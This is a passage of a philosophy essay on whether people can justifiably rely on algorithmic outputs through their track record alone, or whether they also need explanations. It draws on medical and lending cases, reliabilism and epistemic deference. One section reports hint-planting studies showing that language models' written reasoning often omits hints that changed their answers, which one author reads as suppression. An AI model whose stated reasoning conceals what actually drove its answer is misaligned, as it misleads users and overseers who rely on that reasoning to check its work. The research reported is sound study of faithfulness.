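Babic and colleagues do recommend looking at outcomes. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or the hospital may be worse at recognising illness in Black patients. In the second case, the hospital could tell each Black patient it turned away that others were sicker, which would be a reasonable and consistent justification but often a false one.

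An audit also needs a record of past decisions, so it comes too late for the first people affected. The bank could test the black box sooner by running Sam's application again with his race changed, and then with a different address. If either change altered the output, the bank would know that this fact had made a difference in his case. The bank can do this without opening the black box, but the test still reveals what the output depends on, and the defenders say a good justification makes that kind of information unnecessary.

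### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. The defenders of B's arguments suggest that this reasoning is already the kind of justification they want, because it supports the answer even if it does not show how the model arrived at it. The reasoning comes before the answer and can influence it, so their description of it as an after-the-fact rationalisation is not quite accurate. Lanham and colleagues cut some of this reasoning short and put mistakes into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied considerably from task to task, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

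Researchers can measure whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that someone favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

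Young repeated the test on 12 models that their developers have released for others to run. They acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. A model's training method and family predicted its result better than its size did. So unfaithful reasoning is common, but much more so in some models than in others.

These figures are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests also cover only influences that researchers planted, so they do not measure how often a model's reasoning is faithful in ordinary use.

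Someone who reads only a model's answer will usually not learn that the hint mattered. A search for key words found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young thinks this suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but the answers may instead mention it less often because they are shorter and leave more out.

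### When an unfaithful argument is sound

An argument can be sound even if it has nothing to do with how the algorithm reached its output. Steve's debts remain a reason to expect him to default even if the black box relied on his postcode. Similarly, someone who has checked the witness for a greatest common divisor knows the answer is right, however the algorithm found it.

However, an unfaithful explanation can make the output seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis and a language model is right 90% of the time. If the model independently reaches the same diagnosis as she does, the odds that they are right are 7/3 × 9 = 21 to 1, or about 95%. But if she mentioned her diagnosis when she asked the question, and the model would have agreed with whatever she said, its agreement is no evidence and the probability that she is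 right is still 70%. If the model's argument leaves out the influence of her remark, she may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. She may still find a good reason in the argument if she can check it.

Unfaithfulness also matters more when the argument is about probabilities, because such an argument can be accurate and still omit facts on the other side. If the second algorithm could have written an equally convincing argument that Steve would repay, the bank learns little from its having written this one.

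Even a sound argument may not help Steve with his next application. If the bank tells him that his debts were too high, he might spend two years paying them off, only for the black box to reject him again because of his postcode. Defenders of B's arguments would say that this doesn't matter, because the banker makes the decision and will see that she no longer has a good reason to refuse him. But that only helps Steve if she is willing to overrule the algorithm. In most of the experiments on explanations, people accepted at least half of the wrong answers that came with a supporting argument.

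## Can anyone know that an algorithm is reliable without knowing its reasons?

The thought experiment about A and B takes the 99% figure as given. In practice, someone has to establish it by testing A, and then decide whether it applies to the case at hand. People can do this without knowing why A gave any of its outputs, but they need to know what A was right about and whether the test cases were similar enough to the new one.

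### What the 99% is a percentage of

Suppose a blood test detects a disease that 1 person in 1,000 has. Its sensitivity is 99%, which means that 99% of people with the disease test positive. Its specificity is also 99%, which means that 99% of people without the disease test negative. If 100,000 people take the test, these are the expected results:

| Result | People with the disease | People without it | Share of these results that are correct |
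|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Negative | 1 | 98,901 | 99.999% |

The test is right about 99,000 of the 100,000 people, so it is 99% reliable. But only 99 of its 1,098 positive results are correct, because there are so many healthy people that even 1% of them far outnumber the sick. A program that printed "negative" for everyone would be useless, even though it would be right 99.9% of the time.

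This complicates the choice between A and B. On the earlier assumption that both answers were equally common, A would be right in 96.1% of disagreements. Now suppose the question is whether a patient has this disease. A is right about 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, B is right about 80% of each, and their mistakes are independent within each group. A would still be right in 96.1% of all disagreements. But when A's answer is "positive" and B's is "negative", A is right only 2.4% of the time. When the answers are the other way round, A is almost certain to be right. So when the two disagree, accepting the more reliable algorithm's answer is a mistake if that answer is "positive".

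A supporter of the reliability view can reply that the relevant figure is the reliability of positive results, which is 9%. That is sensible, but she then has to say how narrowly to define the group of results. Suppose that 1 in 10 patients with a certain rash has the disease. If the test works equally well on them, 92% of their positive results are correct. A positive result for a patient with the rash is therefore 99%, 9% or 92% reliable, depending on whether one describes it as a test result, a positive result, or a positive result for someone with the rash.

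### The generality problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. Goldman himself raised it in 1979, according to PhilArchive's guide to the topic. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has solved it.

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain that lead to her belief that it is a maple happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and Smith's process belongs to countless types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising maples by their leaves is more so. Identifying trees behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith is doing that too, since she is looking through a window pane. Process reliabilism has no implications about whether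 Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

Conee and Feldman think a solution has to follow a general principle, because otherwise reliabilists could pick whichever type of process gives the verdict they already favour. It also can't rely on a hidden judgement about evidence, for example by treating "belief based on adequate evidence" as a type of process. They find no principle that works. Everyday categories are too broad, since a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't pick out a single type either, because the same event falls under several of them.

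Algorithms face this problem too, even though a program, like the blood test, is a definite thing that runs many times. When a clerk accepts "will default" for Steve, what she accepts can be described as an output of this program, a "will default" output, an output about a self-employed man, or an output from the middle of a recession. The program may have a different success rate for each. So the first premise of the argument for the reliability view, that justification depends only on the reliability of the process, doesn't settle whether she is justified in accepting the output about Steve until someone chooses a description.

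Bishop argues that the problem also affects other theories, because anyone who defends a belief by citing the reliability of her method has to explain why that method's reliability matters when the belief is also the product of many other types of process. If he is right, the problem also affects the stricter reading of the reliability view, on which people must know the success rate. Conee (2013) rejects this argument in *The specificity of the generality problem*, and Matheson (2015) argues in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that evidentialism faces no parallel problem.

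Evidentialists have an advantage because they can tell the clerk to use everything she knows. A patient who knows that her result is positive and that the disease is rare has no excuse for ignoring either fact. But this advice is not much help to someone who has a success rate for each of several groups and none for people who belong to all of them.

### The reference class problem

Statisticians face a version of the same difficulty, called the reference class problem. The probability that Steve will default can depend on which group he is placed in. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises in some form on all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines probabilities as frequencies. Doctors cannot avoid it by treating a probability as their degree of confidence about a patient. Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference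 Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that the real difficulty is deciding which considerations should count.

Suppose the bank once lent to every applicant as a test, and 95% of the algorithm's outputs proved correct. It was correct for 70% of self-employed applicants and 98% of people who had been customers for over ten years. Steve belongs to both groups, but only three earlier applicants did. The bank can't average the two figures, because the algorithm's success rate for people like Steve could be between or outside them.

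It would help to know why the algorithm does badly with the self-employed. If the reason is that their earnings vary from month to month, and Steve has a contract that pays him the same amount every month, the 98% figure probably applies better to him. The bank can work this out without knowing how the algorithm reached its output, but it has to think about which facts about Steve matter, and it can't determine that from the percentages alone.

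The bank can solve part of the problem with more data. Suppose it has two programs that were each right about 950 of 1,000 past applicants, and they disagreed about 60 of them. Since the programs were equally accurate overall, each was right about 30 of the 60. So when they disagree about a new applicant, the bank knows that neither output is better than a coin toss. It has found a group for which the 95% figure is badly wrong, and it needed no explanations to find it. Computer scientists have developed a similar approach called multicalibration, which makes predicted probabilities match real outcomes, on average, within a large number of overlapping groups. This reduces disagreement between models, but there will always be someone with an unusual combination of characteristics.

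### How developers measure reliability

Developers usually measure an algorithm's reliability by testing it on data they held back from training. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, describes how this works in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Developers train the network on some examples with known answers, then count how many of the held-back examples it gets right.

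This is strong evidence if the examples are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the network. If it gets 990 out of 1,000 right, its reliability is probably between 98.2% and 99.5%. Its reliability for a small group is much less certain. If the sample included ten people like Steve and the network was right about all of them, its reliability for such people could still be as low as 74%. A network that is right 74% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting ten in a row right.

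Duede does not think a good record of this kind is enough to justify believing that a network is reliable. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the examples developers held back but behave differently in use. In some fields, unusual events are also so varied and common that no set of examples will include most of them. Scientists could discard the worse networks if they understood how each one worked, but the networks are opaque.

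His argument is convincing about tests that use data from a single source. But developers can also test the algorithm on data from other places, which researchers call external validation. They can run a randomized trial to see whether patients do better when their doctors use the algorithm, and then keep checking its outputs for as long as people use it. None of these methods requires anyone to know the algorithm's reasons. However, they take time and money, and a hospital may skip them.

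### When a good record does not carry over

*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It was about 90% accurate on well-lit, perfectly centred images. In clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system often could not process them, which made extra work for the nurses.

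A sepsis algorithm from Epic, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, is a better-measured case. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Epic had reported that 76% to 83% of the time, the algorithm would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. In Michigan, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% by chance. At the score the hospital used for alerts, the algorithm missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

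These results imply that the algorithm was right in about 80% of the stays, if the absence of an alert counts as a prediction of no sepsis. A program that never gave an alert would have been right in 93%. So the share of correct outputs was a poor guide to the algorithm's value, but researchers discovered its weaknesses by counting outcomes, without needing to know how it worked.

Even a successful trial may not show that an algorithm will work elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical algorithms must be explainable. They report the argument that drug trial results often apply in other settings, whereas an algorithm can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. This weakens London's comparison between black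 boxes and drugs that work for unknown reasons. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can compare their own patients with those in the training data, provided the developers disclose who those patients were.

Conditions also change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted another Epic algorithm to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were arguably just as risky. Eight months later, the virus had mutated, it was infecting different kinds of people, and doctors knew much more about treating it. By then, they argue, hospitals should not have kept relying on the algorithm without independent tests.

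Many hospitals use predictive models without testing their accuracy on local data. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Where hospitals hadn't tested accuracy on their own data, doctors who trusted a model because of its record were probably relying on results from elsewhere.

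### Reliable at what?

An algorithm can be equally reliable everywhere and still be the wrong one to use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

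But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. So a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm reliably predicted costs, but the health systems used it to identify who needed care.

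Both sides of the dispute can cite this study. The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records, so they did not need to explain any individual output. However, they would never have found it just by checking how well the algorithm predicted costs. They also had to know what the algorithm was predicting and have a view about what it should predict.

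Theunissen and Browning discuss a similar case, in which a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals gave people with asthma faster and more intensive treatment. If a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. The network reliably predicted who would die under existing care, but not who could safely go without that care.

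### Decisions with no record of correct answers

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the algorithm against medical records because illness leaves evidence. No similar evidence shows whether a hospital gave a donated organ to the right patient.

Suppose developers find that an algorithm makes the same choice as a hospital's transplant committee in 95% of cases. This shows that it is 95% reliable at predicting the committee's choices. If the committee is unfair to older patients, the algorithm probably will be too, and an algorithm that treated them fairly would get a lower score. To show that an algorithm is 95% reliable at making the right choice, someone would have to establish the right choice in each test case, which they can only do by examining the reasons for and against each option.

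Less dramatic decisions also involve value judgements. Theunissen and Browning point out that even a threshold for diagnosis involves one, because it depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with treating someone unnecessarily. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, likewise holds that no output, however accurate, can determine the right treatment by itself, because the choice also depends on the patient's values, as it did for Dave.

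Supporters of the reliability view could respond by dividing the decision in two. An algorithm would predict how long each patient would live with the organ, and it would need a good record of such predictions, which doctors can check later. A published rule would specify how much weight to give to life expectancy, time on the waiting list and other factors, and would need a good argument to support it. Loi and colleagues' proposal to publish an algorithm's goal works in roughly this way.

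This solution works well for cases that the people who wrote the rule foresaw. It works less well for patients whose situations they did not foresee, and it isn't available when a single black box makes the whole decision. Even so, people do not need to know the reasons for every output. If a fair-minded committee had carefully worked out the right answers to 1,000 test cases, and the algorithm had matched 990 of them, that would be evidence that its next answer was right too, though the evidence would ultimately come from the committee's reasons.

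### Instruments and experts

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and asks what justifies them. People rely on many instruments and experts they don't understand, such as thermometers and mathematicians, but he argues that trust in deep learning has a different basis from trust in either.

People used thermometers and telescopes successfully before anyone could explain them, so an instrument can be opaque and still deserve trust. These instruments work through physical processes. In a thermometer, heat makes mercury expand, and once people have established the conditions in which the thermometer works, they can count on the mercury to keep behaving the same way. Duede thinks no comparable process connects a neural network to the world, since its output is just a mathematical function of its input.

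Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but researchers know which equations it solves and when its methods apply. They don't know which general rules a neural network follows, or whether it follows any that people could understand. This is a challenge for Durán, because he and Formanek first developed computational reliabilism for simulations, and the evidence that justifies trust in a simulation includes knowledge that researchers lack about a neural network.

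Trust in an expert's claim depends on someone understanding the reasons for it. A physicist may believe a theorem without following the proof herself, because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them, so a chain that leads to the network does not end with such a person.

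Duede probably overstates the contrast with thermometers. Training is also a physical process, in which facts about the world affect a network's settings through the data. But accidental features of the data affect them too, and no law of nature ensures that those features will be present next time. His point about experts also applies better to theorems than to predictions. Testimony that a theorem is true has to rest on a proof, but if a network predicts defaults, the expert we ultimately rely on can be a statistician with a record of who defaulted.

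Still, a success rate alone doesn't give users a reason to expect that success to continue. People who trust a thermometer have such a reason, and users of a neural network need one too, but it can be quite general. Theunissen and Browning mention a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors know that skin cancer is usually visible, that the network learned from pictures of skin, and that most of those pictures showed light skin. This lets them tell roughly where to trust the network without an explanation of any output.

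### Are explanations evidence of reliability?

If people need a reason to expect an algorithm's record to continue, explanations might provide one. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), are doubtful. They accept that developers can use explanations to find and correct faults. But developers can then measure the corrected program's reliability by testing it, and users don't need to know how the faults were found. Ferrario and Loi think it would be a mistake to trust an explainable model that had passed a few tests more than an unexplained one that had succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

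They are right about that choice, but they assume the relevant tests are available. In the pneumonia case, developers who tested the model on patient records they had held back would have found nothing wrong, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive treatment. To find out how such patients would do without that treatment, researchers would have had to withhold it. But anyone who learned that the model treated asthma as a sign of low risk could have seen the danger. An explanation can therefore be evidence about how reliable an algorithm will be in conditions that nobody has tested or could ethically test.

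Theunissen and Browning are less optimistic about this. They say that an explanation would have correctly listed asthma as the most important factor but left the doctors as confused as before, because it would not have told them why asthma seemed to protect patients. But a confusing explanation can still be useful if it prompts someone to investigate.

Ferrario and Loi think explanations matter more in deciding whether to trust a doctor who uses an algorithm. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an algorithm about a skin lesion. A heatmap shows that the algorithm's output depended mostly on parts of the picture far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. With such explanations, the doctor and the algorithm together may be more reliable than the algorithm alone. Hospitals rarely have enough data to measure how well a particular doctor works with a particular algorithm,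 and patients are unlikely to see such data. Ferrario and Loi therefore suggest that patients can use the availability of explanations as a substitute for a measured success rate.

It is a poor substitute, because the heatmaps in the JAMA study did little to stop clinicians from following biased algorithms. Holm adds that a heatmap shows where an important feature is but not what it is, so doctors may assume the algorithm was responding to whatever they would have looked for themselves.

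Holm's own argument for explanations is mainly about what doctors need in order to deliberate with patients, and it does not depend on explanations being evidence of reliability. He contrasts two views. On the Validation View, doctors are justified in using a black box if it has passed the kinds of tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation that lets them understand why it produced its output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together. If a system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, her doctor may have good evidence that the system is right but be unable to tell her why this treatment is better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some other medical decisions. Someone who applies the reliability view only to belief could accept his argument.

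Supporters of the reliability view can also accept that explanations are sometimes evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma allow transparency as one of several indicators. On this account, the explanation in the pneumonia case matters because it shows that the model would often be wrong if hospitals used it to decide whom to send home.

They can add that explanations are often weak evidence. Duede notes that current methods show how a network responds to particular inputs, which is not enough to work out when it will fail. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a wrong output can come with a rational-sounding explanation. A long track record in varied conditions will usually be better evidence than plausible explanations.

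This reply works well when such a record exists. When it doesn't, as with a new algorithm or an unfamiliar group of patients, even weak evidence from an explanation may be worth having. But this evidence is about the algorithm in general, so not every user needs to see it. Once one engineer discovers how a model weighs asthma, the hospital can correct the model or restrict its use, and doctors can rely on her finding without reading an explanation for each patient.

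## If explanations help by catching errors, is that only reliability again?

Supporters of the reliability view can accept that arguments sometimes expose an algorithm's mistakes. They can reply that when people use arguments to catch mistakes, the whole decision process becomes more reliable, and that all the justification comes from this added reliability.

Suppose the bank has only algorithm B. An employee examines the argument for each output, and the bank accepts only the outputs whose arguments she passes. She passes 90% of the arguments for right answers and 10% of the arguments for wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 800 are right, and she passes 720 of them. The other 200 are wrong, and she passes 20 of them. So the bank accepts 74% of the outputs, and 97.3% of those are correct. The bank has to decide the other 260 applications some other way.

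B itself is still right only 80% of the time. On this reply, the bank's beliefs come from a process made up of the algorithm, the argument and the employee, and 97.3% of those beliefs are true. If the employee tossed a coin instead of reading the arguments, the bank would accept 400 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so only 80% of its beliefs would be true. The arguments help only because she passes the good ones more often than the bad ones.

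On this reply, justification still depends only on reliability, but explanations can add to justification. Some of the justificatory force then comes from what a person does with an argument, whereas the thought experiment about A and B was supposed to show that all of it comes from the reliability of the algorithms.

### Counting the user as part of the process

Goldman counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, while Durán and Formanek treated the computer as the process. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism has to include both, because a person's belief depends on both the output and how she interprets it.

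Their main example comes from KIARA, a project that develops robots to help the emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. A robot's screen might show "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator could easily conclude that there is no reasonable doubt about the door, whereas someone who knew the system's limitations would be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects. The map could badly mislead a police officer in a contaminated laboratory if she didn't know this.

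Schmidt and Blatt therefore distinguish the reliability of the computer from the reliability of the person and computer together. B is 80% reliable whoever uses it, but the joint reliability depends on the person. If the bank's employee were as discerning as the people who read one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment, only 84% of the outputs she accepted would be correct.

Few users can measure how reliable they are with a particular system. Schmidt and Blatt think most people will have to depend on certifiers, institutions that assess a system together with its users' training. To do this, certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the main design choices and the problems the developers foresee. Schmidt and Blatt think that computational reliabilism can't avoid every demand for transparency, and that the required success rate rises with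 the moral stakes, so 97.3% might be enough for small loans but not for a suspected bomb laboratory.

Including the user in the process makes the reliability view more plausible but less distinctive. If anything that helps people reach true beliefs counts as part of a reliable process, the view implies that people should read arguments whenever reading them helps. The two sides could then agree about which outputs to accept and disagree only about why accepting them is justified. Supporters of the reliability view also face the generality problem again, because they have to say which process the employee is using when she checks a particular argument.

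### Does a verdict make the evidence behind it redundant?

The reliability view best fits the position of the employee's manager. If the employee tells him only that the argument about Steve passed, he should be 97.3% confident in B's output, because he has no other evidence. But the employee has read the argument. If her verdict already reflects everything relevant in the argument, the argument's content adds nothing to the known reliability of her checks.

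Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines a general principle of this kind. He explains screening with a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they indicate that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows this for certain, the fingerprints make no further difference. One fact screens off a second if the second would normally support a conclusion, but knowing whether it holds makes no difference to someone who already knows the first.

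Suppose someone judges from Steve's debts that he will default. His debts seem to support this conclusion, and so does the fact that a sensible person has reached it. Treating these as separate evidence would be double counting, since she made the judgement only because of the debts. Weatherson considers three options. She may have two pieces of evidence after all, the debts may make the judgement redundant, or the judgement may make the debts redundant. He calls the last option "Judgments Screen Evidence" and argues that it is false.

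Judging by the bank's figures, the verdict that an argument passes can leave out information that should affect a manager's confidence in the output. Suppose that in 300 of the 740 arguments that pass, the employee has confirmed a decisive fact by telephone, such as that the applicant's employer has closed, and that 299 of these outputs are correct. The other 440 arguments rest on generalisations about borrowers, and 421 of their outputs are correct. A manager who learns only that an argument passed should be 97.3% confident. His confidence should rise to 99.7% if he also learns that the employee confirmed a decisive fact, and fall to 95.7% if he learns that she relied on a generalisation.

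A supporter of the reliability view can answer by giving each kind of argument its own success rate. But someone has to find out which kind B has produced for Steve, and the only way to do that is to look at the argument's content.

Weatherson's main objection is that the principle leads to a regress. If the judgement that Steve will default replaces his debts as the person's evidence, she can form a second judgement from the first. The second should then replace the first, a third should replace the second, and so on, until she has no evidence left.

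Weatherson gives a counterexample to the reply that the regress is harmless as long as each new judgement agrees with the one before. A man knows he is slightly overconfident about baseball. Whenever his confidence that a team will win is *x*, it ought to be *x* + sin(2π*x*)/50. If he is 80% confident, he ought to be about 78% confident, but if he lowers his confidence to 78%, the formula gives a still lower figure. The formula leaves his confidence unchanged only at 0%, 50% and 100%, and it would be absurd to require him to choose one of these when he knows that the stronger team usually, but not always, wins.

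Weatherson also imagines Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors this far into a shift are usually too cautious. Helen is an exception but has no reason to think so. She judges that a drug is probably right for her patient, though a few more tests would rule out some realistic possibilities in which it would do harm. If her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she could reason that tired doctors are too cautious, become more confident and prescribe the drug at once. Weatherson thinks this would be a serious breach of good practice.

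The case is less convincing than the regress. Perhaps what Helen knows about tired doctors should make her slightly more confident, but not confident enough to risk harming her patient. General information about how doctors reason is a poor substitute for test results, because only the tests can show whether this patient has a condition that would make the drug dangerous.

Elga's account of disagreement supported the advice that Susan should usually trust the more reliable algorithm. Weatherson argues that this account depends on the principle that judgements screen evidence. If he is right and the principle is false, a physician whose evidence strongly supports her diagnosis still has that evidence after an adviser disagrees, and may be entitled to more confidence than her track record suggests. This wouldn't help Susan, because she had overlooked how much Dave cares about food, so her evidence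 did not support chemotherapy. A physician who has reasoned well and one who has overlooked something can feel equally sure, so physicians will often need the track record anyway.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The same issue arises when the verdict comes from someone else. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when a person recognises an authority on some subject, she should adopt the authority's belief, and the fact that the authority holds it should replace her own reasons. She does not have to forget those reasons but should not weigh them against the authority's belief. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who accepts the authority of the law and stops because the light is red, without weighing the law against her hurry.

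The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey (2018) calls it the Track Record Argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose a person makes more mistakes than an authority. If she gives the authority's opinion extra weight but sometimes still follows her own, she will make as few mistakes as the authority when she follows its opinion and as many as before when she doesn't. She can match the authority's record only if she follows the authority every time.

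Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green in about 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are independent of the flashes.

This is close to the original objection about A and B. Someone who knows only that A is right 99% of the time should accept its answer every time, just as the rats always choose green. But Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available, so he is not discussing someone who learns from B's argument that Steve's employer has closed.

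Lackey raises several objections to Zagzebski:

- If a person may not weigh an authority's claim against her other evidence, it is unclear how she could notice that the claim is outrageous. Zagzebski accepts that an order to take 4,000 pills an hour would give a patient reason to stop regarding her physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only see this by comparing the order with what she already knows about pills.
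- When two authorities disagree, the person cannot let both of them replace her reasons, and she has to weigh evidence to choose between them.
- Someone could get the same record as the rats by treating the authority's opinion as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else she has. So even if she should always follow the authority, her own reasons need not drop out.
- She could do better than the rats by following the authority except when she knows that it is wrong.

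The last policy is certain to improve her record, because nobody can know something false. But people often think they know that an authority is wrong when it is right. On yes-or-no questions, overruling an authority improves a person's record only if the authority is wrong in more than half of those cases. The clinicians who overruled formulas did not meet this standard. Lackey's objection refutes the claim that nobody could do better than someone who always follows the authority, but many people would still be wise to follow it.

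Some philosophers take positions in between. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey rejects both the policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own and the policy of always replacing one's own with them. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), objects to replacement when a person and an authority already agree. Under replacement, a student who has proved a theorem would have to stop basing her belief on the proof once she learned that her professor accepted the theorem. Hexsel, by contrast, defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's thesis, on which it is rational to disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

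Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to algorithms that outperform human experts. He thinks replacing one's own reasons with an algorithm's judgment is more dangerous than replacing them with a person's. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which can alert others that something is wrong, but many algorithms give no such signs. Users may also assume that an algorithm with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account. If they drop those reasons and the algorithm supplies none, they won't understand why its answer might be right.

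Lange proposes that people defer to a proven algorithm by default, but withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

- The question falls outside the range on which people have validated the algorithm.
- There is evidence that the algorithm is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human expert or another algorithm of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the algorithm plausibly did not consider.

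B's bare disagreement would not count against A under these rules, because B is much less reliable, but its argument about Steve's employer would count if A plausibly had no access to the news. The rules come close to the position of those who defend B's arguments. They are also compatible with including the user in the process, since a person who follows them well will accept fewer wrong answers. Lange presents his account as adding an algorithm's outputs to the user's own reasons, but in most cases it would look just like Zagzebski's, because a user who finds none of the four situations defers.

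### A proof that a machine has written

Arguments about loans are probabilistic, so it is hard to separate the force of their content from the success rate of the people who check them. This is easier with mathematical proofs. Suppose a language model writes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Some come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can check every step. The others contain only ordinary written proofs, which nobody has checked.

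The model's reliability hardly matters once a proof has passed the check, as with the witness for a greatest common divisor. But if a manuscript has no Lean proof, the model's track record is very important to anyone who can't follow the mathematics.

A checked proof might justify belief in a theorem through its content or through the reliability of the checker. Which one it is seems to depend on the believer. The reliability view fits someone who knows only that Lean, a proof checker, accepted the proof. She doesn't know what the proof contains, so her justification comes from the reliability of Lean and of the people who translated the theorem into it. If they mistranslated the theorem, even a flawless proof would establish the wrong statement.

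A mathematician who follows every step of the proof is in a different position, because she can see that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. A supporter of the reliability view will say that her reasoning is just another checker, and that it justifies her belief because she rarely accepts a bad proof. This is partly right, because she would be no better justified than before if she read the proof without following it.

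Weatherson discusses a case from David Christensen that seems to support the reliability view. A woman solves a simple logic puzzle correctly and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people bad at logic. Her premises still entail her conclusion, but Christensen thinks she should be less confident in it. So evidence that a reasoner is unreliable can apparently weaken the justification that even a perfect proof provides.

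However, it doesn't follow that, before she heard about the drug, her justification consisted of evidence that she was reliable. Weatherson compares simple inferences with reading a kitchen scale. Someone with no idea whether the scale is accurate is not justified in believing its reading. But if people needed a similar guarantee before every inference, they could never begin, because establishing the guarantee would require further inferences. He concludes that people can be justified in making the most basic inferences without first having evidence that these are reliable, though later evidence can give them reason for doubt.

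If that is right, a black box is like the scale, because we need evidence that it is reliable before we accept its output, whereas we can accept the conclusion of a simple proof just by following it. This is a problem for the stricter reading of the reliability view, on which all justification comes from *knowing* that something is reliable. It does not refute the looser reading. A follower of Goldman can say that basic inferences justify beliefs because they are reliable, whether or not anyone knows it.

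The remaining disagreement is about which explains the other, reliability or the support that reasons give a conclusion. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, rather than just a record of past successes. A valid form of inference has such a tendency because its premises and conclusion are related in a way that rules out true premises with a false conclusion. It seems odd to say that the premises support the conclusion only because people who reason this way are usually right. On the reasons view, the inference is reliable because the premises support the conclusion.

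Arguments about loans fall in between. Suppose 85% of borrowers with debts like Steve's default. That figure is a kind of success rate, since it is how often a prediction of default based on such debts would be right, but it describes borrowers rather than any algorithm. An employee who has confirmed it from the bank's records is relying on a pattern among borrowers that would be there even if B had never existed.

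### Understanding why an answer is right

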